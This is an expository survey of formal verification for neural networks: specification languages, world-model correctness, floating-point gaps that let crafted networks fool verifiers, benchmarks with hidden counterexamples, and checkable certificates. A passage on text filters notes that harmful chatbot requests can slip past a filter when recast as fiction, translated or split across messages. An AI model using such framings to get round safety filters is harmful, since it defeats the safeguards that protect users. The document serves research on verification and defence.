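Competition verifiers read properties in a language called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, and the property holds if no input fits the description. In version 1.0, a file could refer only to the inputs and outputs of a single run of a single network. Users had to build anything else into the network. For example, the taxiway benchmark's developers added connections that copied the network's inputs to its outputs, because the file could not otherwise compare the two. Monotonicity required self-composition, which means joining two copies of the network into one.

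Version 2.0 removes these restrictions. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt, 2026) formally defines its syntax, type system and semantics. A file can now refer to several networks, or to several runs of one network, and relate all their inputs and outputs. To check whether an output rises with the first input, a user describes two runs of the same network in which x′₁ ≥ x₁, the other inputs are equal and the output for x′ is lower. Version 2.0 also allows non-linear arithmetic.

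Two of the 2026 benchmarks exist only in the new version and apply it to ACAS Xu. In the monotonic benchmark, four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50 properties. In the isomorphic benchmark, whose name suggests that it compares networks with the same structure, α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties and refuted four. Ladner and colleagues do not describe either benchmark, so the practical importance of the 50 violations is unclear. A score can move slightly in the wrong direction without changing the advisory, and the training described by Katz and colleagues was not meant to make the scores monotonic.

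Such rules can be stated, but most verifiers cannot yet check them. Only five of the thirteen entrants settled any of the monotonic properties, and only four settled any of the isomorphic ones.

### Correctness relative to a model of the world

The rules described so far leave most outputs unspecified. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, specified the right output for every relevant picture, which comes closer to total correctness than anything else in this field. They did so by describing how the pictures arise instead of what they look like. Their specification has three parts:

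- a set of states of the world, such as all the positions a camera may take;
- an observation process, which determines the pictures that each state can produce;
- a function that gives the true answer for each state.

The precondition is that some permitted state could have produced the image. The postcondition is that the network's output is within a stated error of the right answer for every such state. The state determines the right answer, so no one has to define it in terms of pixels.

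In one case study, a camera looks along a straight road with a centre line and two side lines. The camera can be up to 40 units (about 2 metres) to either side of the centre line and turn up to 60 degrees either way. A geometric formula traces a ray from each pixel to the road or sky and gives the pixel the brightness found there. A small convolutional network then estimates the camera's offset and angle from the resulting 32-by-32-pixel picture.

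Yang and Rinard's program, Tiler, bounds the error as follows:

1. Divide the states into tiles. Each tile covered 0.1 units of offset and 0.1 degrees of angle, which gave 960,000 tiles.
2. For each tile, note the range of true answers, from l to u.
3. Calculate the lowest and highest brightness that each pixel can have for any state in the tile. These ranges form a box that contains every picture the tile can produce.
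4. Use mixed-integer programming to find the network's lowest and highest output, l′ and u′, on that box.
5. Take the larger of u′ − l and u − l′ as the tile's error bound.

Suppose a tile covers offsets from 10.0 to 10.1 and the network's estimates lie between 9.7 and 10.6. The error is at most 0.6, which would occur if the true offset were 10.0 and the estimate 10.6. The largest bound over all the tiles applies to every picture the model can produce.

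The calculation took about 15 hours on 40 processors and proved that the offset error never exceeds 12.66 units, or about 63 centimetres, and the angle error never exceeds 7.13 degrees. For 99 percent of the states, the offset error is below 2.65 units. The largest offset error found by sampling was 9.12 units, so much of the global bound reflects real errors by the network. The rest comes from the width of the tiles and from boxes that include pictures no camera position can produce.

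This network estimates numbers, but the result also gives a guarantee for a classifier. Suppose a program uses the sign of the estimated offset to report only which side of the centre line the camera is on. The program is certain to be right whenever the camera is more than 12.66 units from the line, which is true for 68 percent of the offsets. The guarantee has an exact precondition and postcondition, and it does not depend on test pictures.

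The guarantee depends on the model of the road, which contains no other vehicles, shadows, bends or worn paint, so Smith's objection about the moon applies fully. Yang and Rinard also know of no practical way to decide whether a given picture could have come from a permitted state. However, a program can easily check whether the picture lies in one of the boxes. If it does, the network's estimate is within the range already calculated for that box.

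The number of tiles limits the method to worlds with few variables. If the camera's height could also vary and Tiler divided it into 100 steps, there would be 96 million tiles, and the computation would take about two months on the same computers. Larger tiles reduce the number but leave more ReLU units unstable. In the case study, tiles wider than 0.2 took more time in total.

Later benchmarks use similar specifications but replace the geometric formula with a learned generator. In one from the 2026 competition, the generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates that distance from the picture. The estimate must stay close to the chosen value while the distance and four numbers controlling the surroundings vary slightly. α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 properties and refuted 12. The generator can produce more varied scenes than Yang and Rinard's formula, but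 nobody has proved that its vehicles appear at the requested distances.

### Why perception has few such rules

Engineers can write rules for ACAS Xu because each input is a quantity with a name and a unit, and because they know which manoeuvres are dangerous. Tables of personal data also have named inputs, but nobody knows in advance which applicants will repay a loan, so rules for such data mostly compare applicants instead of stating the right decision. In a photograph, the brightness of a single pixel means almost nothing by itself, and a pedestrian can appear anywhere in the frame. A rule about pedestrians therefore needs a model that connects them to pixels, and adequate models exist only for very simple scenes.

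A useless classifier may satisfy the rules even where they are easy to write. Properties 5 to 10 apply to only five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The rules for the other 40 require that "clear of conflict" score at most 1,500 in some situations, not be the worst advisory in others, and not be the best when an intruder is close ahead. A network that ignored its inputs and always gave "strong right" a score of 0, "clear of conflict" 1 and the other advisories 2 would satisfy every rule that applies to those 40 networks. It would also be monotonic and perfectly robust, but it would keep the aircraft turning right for ever.

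## Errors in verifiers and gaps between the model and the running program

Researchers have found verifiers that gave wrong answers because of bugs. They have also found answers that were right about the network as a mathematical function but wrong about the program that runs it, because computers round numbers.

### Proofs over real numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the running network uses floating-point arithmetic, which stores a fixed number of digits. The common single-precision format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. It can represent 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again.

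Suppose a classifier with one input x computes

margin = (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 − 0.5.

Over the real numbers, the classifier's margin equals x − 0.5, and a verifier can correctly prove that the classifier is robust at x = 1 with a radius of 0.1. But in single precision, the program computes a margin of −0.5 at x = 1 and returns the wrong class. It would compute the correct margin, 0.5, in double precision or with the subtraction done first.

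Ordinary networks don't contain such constants, but every operation can introduce a relative error of up to one part in 17 million. The total error depends on the order in which the program adds numbers, which differs between libraries and processors. The same weights can therefore define slightly different functions on two machines.

### Counterexamples to verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned these differences into counterexamples. They trained two small convolutional networks to be robust, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. For each network they took 32 test pictures that MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, had proved robust. They then attacked five ways of computing convolutions, all available in the software library PyTorch:

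1. Darken the picture until MIPVerify can only just prove robustness.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the altered picture with the smallest margin.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel, without leaving the perturbation set, and keep those that lower the margin the program computes.

The first step uses continuity. As an input changes gradually from one that is robustly classified to one that is misclassified, the smallest margin in its perturbation set changes continuously from positive to negative, so at some point it is positive but smaller than the rounding error.

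The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 combinations of picture and program. Thirty-two of these successes were against the Winograd algorithm, which is fast but has larger rounding errors. The experiment used darkened pictures because their margins were tiny, so it does not show that rounding often invalidates certificates for ordinary pictures. Rounding matters more when an attacker can choose the input.

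Loose bounds give incomplete verifiers some accidental protection. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones. This protection fails if the attacker also supplies the network. Jia and Rinard built a network whose decision depends on a unit that never switches on in exact arithmetic but comes so close that rounding can activate it. CROWN certified the network as robust, but Jia and Rinard found counterexamples for all five programs. *Fooling a complete neural network verifier*, by Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, likewise uses rounding errors to construct a network for which a complete verifier gives a wrong result. Such attacks are a concern for anyone who relies on a verifier when accepting a network from a stranger.

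Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that even a verifier that accounts for its own rounding can fail. Such a verifier guarantees only that its bounds contain the network's exact output. In the example above, the exact margin at x = 1 is 0.5, but the single-precision program computes −0.5, which falls outside tight bounds around 0.5. A network can use a calculation like this to detect the precision or order of operations and change its behavior accordingly. Szász and colleagues built such networks, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for them.

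### Allowing for rounding

Verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary, or requiring a small positive margin, can allow for the program's rounding error, but this gives a guarantee only if someone has proved how large that error can be. If no computed score differs from its exact value by more than 0.0001, a proven margin above 0.0002 is enough.

A verifier can obtain safe bounds by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and by adding an allowance for errors in the running program. Jia and Rinard point out that the allowance depends on how that program works. Switching to a faster convolution algorithm or a less precise chip could invalidate the guarantee, so they recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results cover.

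Quantised networks can avoid the problem, because their weights and intermediate values are multiples of fixed steps. If both steps are 0.01, every exact weighted sum is a multiple of 0.0001. As long as the program's error stays below 0.00005, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum, and the verifier and the program agree. Developers who quantise a network after verifying it have to verify it again, because quantisation changes the function.

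Quantisation makes a proof apply to the running network but does not make the network robust, as the heavily quantised traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition illustrate.

### Borderline counterexamples

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's constraints by up to a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changed the problem, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct.

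The two-class network used earlier, whose label changes at x = −0.25, illustrates this. Suppose the property is that the margin stays positive for x between −0.5 and −0.25005. The property holds, because the margin at the upper end is 0.00005. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, another verifier could submit x = −0.24996 as a counterexample, since the margin there is −0.00004. The organisers would have accepted both the proof and the counterexample.

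In 2026 the organisers required the input of a counterexample to meet the specification exactly. They ran the network on that input themselves, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, and checked the outputs against the specification. If the outputs met the conditions for a counterexample only to within 0.0001, the organisers gave the result a separate verdict, "correct with tolerance". The verifier received full points, but the organisers did not use its result to penalise another verifier that had reported a proof. Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but a borderline output no longer counts as evidence that a proof is false.

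The reference run itself uses floating-point arithmetic, so a different version of the software could change the verdict in a very close case. Using the same version each time makes the verdict reproducible, but does not show what the network would compute in exact arithmetic.

### What the 2026 error counts mean

Eight of the thirteen verifiers gave answers that the organisers recorded as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample.

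| Verifier | Recorded errors | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Sentence classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classifiers (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Encoded logic formulas (14) |
| ACT | 10 | Slanted digits (7) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Vehicle distances (2) |
| CORA | 1 | Encoded logic formulas (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

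These figures include both false proofs and cases in which a verifier reported a violation without a valid counterexample. For example, Agate, an early prototype, made 15 errors on a benchmark of 69 properties of networks for power grids. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of those properties. If its proofs are right, at most seven of Agate's errors can be false proofs, and at least eight must be unsupported reports of violations. α,β-CROWN's single error concerns a property that no other verifier settled. Since nobody produced a counterexample to contradict a proof, the organisers most likely rejected α,β-CROWN's own counterexample.

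The counts can also miss false proofs, because the organisers usually detect one only when another verifier finds a counterexample. On the vehicle-distance benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved eight properties and left one undecided. SobolBox received credit for nine proofs, which must include the undecided property. SobolBox also made two errors on this benchmark, so its extra proof is somewhat suspect, but the competition had no way to check it.

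### Benchmarks with known answers

Benchmarks can expose such errors if their designers know the answers in advance. The SAT ReLU benchmark consists of 100 networks that encode random logic formulas, much as in the hardness proof by Sälzer and Lange. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the networks that encode them have a counterexample. In 2026, four verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and vibecheck, got all 100 right. SuperSimple made 14 errors, all on formulas that have a solution.

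These networks have only one hidden layer and little in common with trained classifiers, so they test only part of a verifier's code. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) instead trained small networks of several types to contain hidden counterexamples. They picked a random point near the edge of a perturbation set and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin while withstanding attacks everywhere else. Training on each new attack tended to undo the resistance to earlier ones, so they kept the 300 most recent perturbations of each input in the training data.

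They then ran much stronger attacks, with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps each, and discarded every counterexample the attacks found. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary, which helps explain why attacks miss them.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave false proofs for networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a window across the picture and replaces the numbers in it with their average. Both relied on a software package called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When the windows overlapped, the package silently computed wrong bounds. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou, Shen and colleagues sent them the test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix. The shared bug shows that agreement between two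 verifiers is weak evidence if they use the same code.

The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 19 of the 20 vision-transformer problems with hidden counterexamples. Its developers suspected a problem in how it used the solver Gurobi, but the exact cause remained unknown. In that year's competition, Marabou had reported proofs for an entire vision-transformer benchmark, and these were also unsound. No verifier gave a false proof for the fully connected networks or for the convolutional networks with ReLU units and no pooling, so the tests found faults in how verifiers handle less common layers rather than in their basic methods.

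A hidden counterexample no longer tests a verifier's proofs once the verifier's attack can find that counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version of the benchmark in which every instance had a counterexample, so any reported proof was probably a bug. In the 2026 version, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the 60 instances and vibecheck for 39. These results show that the attacks are good, but they show little about the code that produces proofs. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) instead uses instances for which the correct answer is always "robust".

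### Certificates that another program can check

Tests can reveal bugs in a verifier but cannot show that none remain. A mature verifier is a large library for several platforms, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls verifying it directly close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can output a certificate with each proof, which a much smaller program, the checker, can confirm. A bug in the verifier may then produce a certificate that the checker rejects, but it cannot make a correct checker accept a false proof.

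A counterexample is enough to certify that a property is violated. For a property that holds, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a certificate that is a tree of the cases into which the verifier split the problem. Each final case has a list of multipliers, one for each constraint. Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results gives an obvious contradiction.

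The network with margin 1 + a − b, where a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x + 0.5), provides an example for x between −1 and 1. A counterexample would need 1 + a − b ≤ 0. If unit a is off, the other constraints include

a = 0, x ≤ 0 and b ≤ 0.5x + 0.5.

If a is off, then a = 0 and x ≤ 0. Adding the condition for a counterexample, the bound on b, and half of x ≤ 0 (multipliers 1, 1 and 0.5) then gives 0.5 ≤ 0, which is false. If a is on, then a = x and b = x + 0.5, and substituting these into the condition gives the same contradiction. The checker has to confirm the sums, the bound on b, and that "on" and "off" cover all the possibilities. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers, and the checker can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

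Certificates can become very large. If a search ends in five million cases, and each needs 1,000 multipliers of eight bytes, the certificate takes 40 gigabytes. One way to shorten it is to prove a bound once, at the top of the search tree, and reuse it in every case below.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reduces the work by first looking for a simplified network that has the property, using any verifier. Once it finds one, it produces a certificate with two parts, one proving the property for the simplified network and the other showing that the result carries over to the original. Certificates may also speed up the verifier's search. *PICID* (2025) uses proofs to learn rules like those that NeuralSAT stores.

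The checker must also be correct, but it is small enough for people to verify. The first certified checker for neural networks was written and proved correct in the same language, Imandra. But certificates are still far from standard. Zhou, Shen and colleagues note that proof-producing methods are tied to particular verifiers, and the competition does not yet require certificates for proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal.

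### From the network file to the whole system

Even a certified proof applies only to the network as the checker interprets it. To use most verifiers, developers first convert the trained network to a file format called ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX has no formal semantics. Its documentation for convolution, for example, describes the operation in a single sentence, without a formula. Two programs can therefore interpret the same file differently. A working group has begun to develop a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

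The code around the network can also change what a proof means. Many programs normalise a picture before the network sees it, by subtracting an average brightness from each pixel and dividing by a typical spread. This step is often not part of the network file. Suppose the program divides by 0.25, and a developer proves robustness for changes of up to 0.01 in the network's inputs. The verifier has made no mistake, but the proof covers changes of only 0.0025 in the original pixels, a quarter of what the developer may think it covers.

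Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, address this with a language in which users can specify both a network and the calculations around it. The platform adds these calculations to the network and passes the result to one of nine verifiers. It can also handle several networks in sequence, such as one that processes a picture before another classifies it.

Extending the guarantee to the machine code would require a proof that every score the compiled program computes is within a stated error of the value the formulas give. The Signal proof shows that machine code can be verified when a specification exists. A classifier's code has one, because the layers and weights determine what the program should compute.

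Engineers can then use a property of the network as one step in a proof about a larger system. Vehicle, another specification language that Cordeiro and colleagues describe, can pass such properties to the proof assistant Agda. For instance, a proof that a controller keeps a car on the road could rely on a proven limit on the network's steering commands. If that limit comes from a verifier that doesn't produce a checkable certificate, a bug in the verifier can invalidate that proof.

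## Which notions have a formal definition and which do not

Better verifiers and checkable certificates can remove errors from a proof, but a property has to be written down formally before anyone can prove it. The table sorts the main notions of robustness and correctness by whether researchers have agreed on a formula and whether a program can check it. A notion with several competing formulas still counts as defined.

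| Notion | Accepted formal definition? | Verifier? | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Defined and verified* | | | |
| Local robustness within a radius | Yes, in several versions | Yes | Covers only the neighbourhoods of listed inputs |
| Robustness of a noise-smoothed classifier | Yes | Yes, by sampling | Many runs per answer, small chance of a false certificate |
| Rotations, shifts and similar changes | Yes | Yes | The picture must change exactly as the formula describes |
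| Patches | Yes | Yes, by voting | Size and number of patches fixed in advance |
| Replaced words | Yes | Yes | Only replacements on a list |
| Altered training data | Yes | Yes, by voting | Few changes if the task is hard |
| Failure rate for a given source of inputs | Yes | Yes, by sampling | Holds only for the source sampled |
| Rules for measured quantities, such as aircraft positions | Yes | Yes | Rules leave most outputs open |
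| *Defined, but verified only for small networks or narrow sets* | | | |
| Global robustness | Yes, with exceptions near the decision boundary | Yes | Small networks, or designs with a built-in Lipschitz constant |
| Monotonicity, individual fairness, equivalence | Yes | A few | Requires comparing two runs or two networks |
| Failure rate with certain bounds | Yes | Yes | Only a handful of inputs |
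| Correctness relative to a model of the scene | Yes | Yes | Very simple scenes |
| *Not defined* | | | |
| Sameness as people see it | No | No | Every known distance only approximates it |
| Correctness on any clear picture | Only with human judges | No | People must label each attack |
| Correctness on all natural inputs | No | No | Nobody can describe the set |
| Sameness of meaning in text | No | No | Word lists and embeddings only approximate it |

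Most research is on local robustness (the first row) because, as Alberti and colleagues point out, it is well defined even for pictures and text. The last four rows are closer to what users usually want.

### True labels that change within the radius

A robustness certificate is useful only if every picture in the perturbation set has the same true label as the original. Suppose a verifier proves that a network outputs "3" for every picture within some distance of a handwritten 3. If a person can turn that 3 into a clear 5 without exceeding the distance, the certificate guarantees that the network will misclassify the 5 as a 3.

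Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, describes such pictures as invariance-based adversarial examples, because the network's answer stays the same when it ought to change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define them using a labelling oracle O. This is an imagined function that gives every picture its true label, or ⊥ if no label fits. If a classifier f is right about x, then a picture x′ within distance ε of x is an invariance-based adversarial example when

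f(x′) = f(x), but O(x′) ≠ O(x) and O(x′) ≠ ⊥.

An ordinary adversarial example has f(x′) ≠ f(x), and researchers assume that O(x′) = O(x), where O stands for human judgement. O is the only symbol here without an exact meaning.

A smaller L∞ radius avoids covering pictures of other digits but excludes changes that a classifier ought to tolerate. Shifting a digit by one pixel or tilting the camera can change pixels at the digit's edges by almost 1, and any radius large enough to cover such a change also covers pictures of other digits.

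A distance that placed every picture closer to all pictures with the same label than to any picture with a different one would supply the missing specification, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given the distance, anyone could classify digits perfectly with ten labelled examples, one per digit, by choosing the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides such a distance, which is 0 between pictures with the same label and 1 between all others.

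### An experiment with certified digit classifiers

Tramèr and colleagues tested how much this matters for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test pictures, a program searched slightly shifted or rotated pictures of other digits for the closest match. It then altered the test picture to resemble that match, changing no pixel by more than 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 pictures by hand. Forty people labelled samples of the altered pictures, mixed with unaltered ones. At least 70 percent of the labellers agreed on a digit other than the original for 37 percent of the program's pictures and 88 percent of the handmade ones.

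The researchers then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87 percent at a radius of 0.4. It gave 96 percent of the program's pictures their original label, but its labels matched the people's on only 63 percent (60 in the paper's introduction). On the handmade pictures, they matched 12 percent of the time, barely above the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten digits.

The certificate was mathematically correct, but its radius was too large for it to mean what users would expect. At a radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust at two pictures with different labels. At 0.4, an attacker can still reduce the contrast between black and white from 1 to 0.2.

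Robust training also made networks worse at detecting real changes to a picture's class. Among the pictures that people relabelled at this radius, an ordinary network's labels matched the new human labels on 51 percent. Binary-ABS, a network designed for robustness, matched them on only 8 percent, although its measured robust accuracy at the same radius was 60 percent. Even training for radii below 0.1 lowered the agreement. The samples were small, but agreement fell consistently as the training radius grew.

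A network can be too robust and still do well on test pictures if the data lacks pictures on which it would fail. Suppose an input consists of two numbers. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the true class. The second is 1 or −1, and its sign matches that of the first in 95 percent of the collected data. A classifier that uses only the second number is 95 percent accurate and robust at a radius of 0.99. But changing the first number by slightly more than 0.5 can change the true class without changing the classifier's output. Tramèr and colleagues used a similar construction to explain their results. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data brought robust networks closer to human judgement, but the ordinary network was still closer.

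The radii verifiers can currently handle for photographs are probably too small for this to happen often. Tramèr and colleagues cite changes of 25/255 per number that reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 pictures, and one of 16/255 that made a cat look like a shower curtain. The per-pixel certificates described earlier for photographs reach 8/255 at most.

### Counterexamples that an expert would reject

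People can also disagree with a verifier's report of a failure. In their study of false positives, Afzal and colleagues let the oracle give a picture several labels, so an ambiguous digit can count as both a 0 and a 6. A counterexample is a false positive if the network's answer is among the oracle's labels for the altered picture.

People could not label thousands of counterexamples, so an ensemble of existing networks replaced the expert. A label counted if at least three of the nine networks predicted it for digits, or at least four of the 13 for CIFAR-10. The ensembles rejected 5.7 percent of the 3,320 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN produced for digits and 3.4 percent of the 2,231 it produced for CIFAR-10. The paper's headline rates of 6.9 and 1.95 percent match only one network and radius for each dataset.

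The researchers checked the ensemble, which substitutes for an expert, by hand on one of the digit networks, with a radius of 0.03. It had rejected 48 of 695 counterexamples, but 13 of those were genuine failures of the network. It had also accepted 44 that a person would reject. By these counts, 79 counterexamples, or 11.4 percent, were false positives (the paper reports 12.86 percent), and the ensemble had found only 35 of them, fewer than half.

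Afzal and colleagues also put the ensemble into the specification. If E(x) is the set of labels that the ensemble gives the original picture, they require that

f(x′) ∈ E(x) for every x′ within ε of x.

This is a complete formula, since E consists of networks, and α,β-CROWN can check it. On the same network, the share of false positives among the counterexamples fell to 3.2 percent. But the number of pictures with a proof rose only from 294 to 307, because the verifier found a different counterexample for most of the others. Ambiguous digits therefore explain very little of this network's lack of robustness. The new formula is also wrong wherever enough members of the ensemble make the same mistake.

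### Any clear picture counts

An attacker who can submit any picture has no reason to start from a test picture. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, propose a contest without a radius. A classifier has to answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and it loses if anyone finds a picture that every human judge calls a bird and it calls a bicycle, or the reverse. With F(x) for its answer, the requirement for every picture x is

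if all judges label x "bird", then F(x) = "bird" or F(x) = "abstain",

and the same for bicycles. This comes close to a specification of the whole task. It excludes borderline pictures, which make classification robustness impossible to satisfy, and it covers rotations, stickers, drawings and anything else an attacker can think of. To rule out classifiers that always abstain, the organisers require correct answers on 80 percent of a private set of ordinary pictures.

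The formula's precondition refers to people, so a verifier cannot use it and the contest can only test classifiers. Attackers receive the code and weights, and the first classifier to survive for 90 days wins half of the prize money. Surviving would be impressive, but it would not bound the failure rate, because attackers do not choose pictures at random and may all overlook the same weakness.

Finding unrestricted examples sometimes takes no expertise. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) collected cases from users of a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. They fooled the app with everyday objects and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

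### The inputs a classifier will meet

A weaker goal is correctness on the pictures that a classifier will be given in use. Researchers call this set the data manifold, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases it has no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is the union of small regions around the training inputs. This union is awkward to write into a specification when there are millions of inputs, and it misses most of the manifold because new pictures hardly ever fall that close to the training pictures.

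Regions large enough to cover new photographs would also include pictures with other labels, as with the digits. Learned generators only approximate the set, and failure-rate bounds rely on samples from the set instead of a description of it.

Goodfellow and Papernot raise the possibility that no classifier will ever be both fully accurate and fully robust, in which case there would be nothing to verify. They compare this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all learning algorithms are equally accurate on new inputs when averaged over every possible dataset. That average includes datasets in which tiny changes to an input alter its label. If small changes never alter the label, the theorem does not apply and so does not rule out a robust and accurate classifier. When they wrote in 2017, it was an open question whether some similar theorem rules one out.

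### Meaning in text

Text lacks even a rough equivalent of the pixel distance. The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, since inserting "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. A good translation preserves the meaning even though it changes every word. Albarghouthi considers finding the right specification one of the hardest problems in verification, and the least discussed. Language and source code are among the areas Albarghouthi mentions where the usual distances make little sense.

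If a request to a chatbot is harmful, a filter for harmful requests must give the same label to every request with the same meaning, but "the same meaning" has no formal definition. Verifiers can check whether the label stays the same when words are replaced with synonyms from a list. But a user can also present the request as a scene in a novel, write it in another language or spread it over several messages, and no list of replacements generates all of these versions.

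The text alone may not determine the right label. "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" and "Which cleaning products produce poisonous gas together?" have largely the same answer. Whether the second question is harmful depends on who asks it and why. If two people type the same words with different intentions, a filter that receives only the words cannot treat both correctly.

### From embeddings to the things embedded

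Networks process lists of numbers, so a program must first turn a sentence, a switch setting or a speed into numbers. This step is the embedding. Cordeiro and colleagues write the complete calculation as u(f(e(x))), where e is the embedding, f the network and u the function that turns its output back into an answer. To prove something about a program that uses this calculation, one needs three results:

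1. The network f has some property P, stated in terms of numbers.
2. Any network with property P, combined with e and u, behaves as required on the original objects.
3. If it behaves that way, the whole program meets its specification.

Neural network verifiers provide only the first result. The embedding gap, described earlier for sentences, separates it from the second.

Even for a yes/no question, the simplest query includes inputs that cannot occur. If "yes" is encoded as 0 and "no" as 1, the query allows any number between 0 and 1. A proof for the whole interval also covers both real answers, but a counterexample at 0.97 corresponds to neither. The user can require the input to be exactly 0 or 1, but 20 such questions have over a million combinations of answers, and the verifier may have to consider many of them separately.

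The gap is manageable when the embedding has a formula with a known meaning. For the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, e only rescales distances, angles and speeds, so a program can translate a rule about feet and seconds into one about the network's inputs. The specification language Vehicle lets users write e and u into the specification and generates the queries for the verifier. For sentences, e is usually another learned network. The second result would then require showing that e maps every sentence with a certain meaning into the verified region, which software cannot prove until someone defines that meaning.

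### The dispute over small distances

Gilmer and colleagues argue that research on small perturbations has little to do with security. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes too small to notice, and found none. People who stream a boxing match illegally must evade automatic copyright detection, but their viewers will accept a cropped picture. Spammers write their messages from scratch. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could calculate a subtle pattern of stickers, but could also cover the sign with a bag or knock it down.

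They also point out that attackers can submit unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Robust training often makes this easier because it lowers ordinary accuracy. On average, the interval-trained CIFAR-10 network described earlier, with 57 percent accuracy, would fail after two or three pictures, while a network with over 90 percent accuracy would last for ten or more.

Robustness to small changes does not ensure robustness to other changes. Gilmer and colleagues examined a digit classifier that had withstood many attempts to break it with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Its accuracy fell to zero when they let an attacker change the background freely but not the strokes or their surroundings. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also made the classifier err, typically after six tries.

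Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagrees with part of this. He argues in a separate subsection that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. A simple formula can produce a harmful alteration for almost any undefended network, even though random changes would practically never produce the same one. He recommends choosing a classifier according to how often attackers will be present.

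The certified networks from the 2026 competition allow a rough calculation. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets 93 percent of unaltered pictures right and no attacked ones. The best certified network at 2/255 gets 83.5 percent of unaltered pictures right and at least 66 percent of attacked ones. If p is the share of inputs that come from attackers, the certified network is sure to do better overall when

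66p > 9.5(1 − p),

which means when p is more than about one in eight. At 8/255, with 57.2 percent accuracy and 35.5 percent certified accuracy, about half of all inputs would have to be attacks. Even this calculation assumes that attackers stay within the radius, which is what Gilmer and colleagues doubt.

Another defence is that small-distance robustness was meant only as a test bed. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and the others who introduced the measure in its present form wanted a toy problem that was easy to evaluate. They could give every picture within the radius the label of the original without asking anyone to label it, and they hoped that solutions would also work for other problems. In practice, the best methods optimised the measure directly and did not help with other problems. Goodfellow still considers such work useful basic research if it reveals something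 about how networks work.

The best argument for the measure is that robustness at a small enough radius is necessary for correctness. If people agree that every picture within the radius belongs to the same class, a classifier that changes its output there must misclassify at least one of them. The argument does not apply to ambiguous pictures, as the false positives among the digits show, but these are a minority.

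Robustness within a radius is only a necessary condition for correctness, so it is better suited to exposing faults than to ranking classifiers. Of two networks that fail, the one that fails less often within the radius is not necessarily closer to correct, because it may have gained its robustness by ignoring real differences or by making more mistakes on unaltered images. Developers should therefore report ordinary accuracy and performance under other kinds of change alongside certified accuracy, and use a radius within which people have confirmed that the labels stay the same.

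### Claims about the safety of AI in general

A similar dispute concerns much larger claims. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose that critical machines should act only on designs and programs that come with a proof of safety. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would not run without such a proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a related programme that combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. It accepts bounds on the probability of harm as well as absolute proofs.

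Critics object that nobody has a formula for identifying which DNA sequences would harm people, and that predicting the harm would require a model of the human body far beyond present science. A proof about a machine's design also does not show that the physical machine matches the design. Supporters reply that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, and that many useful properties are narrower, such as never producing a listed pathogen or never accepting a login without the right key. They also expected AI to make proofs take much less work, and the Signal proof suggests that they were right.

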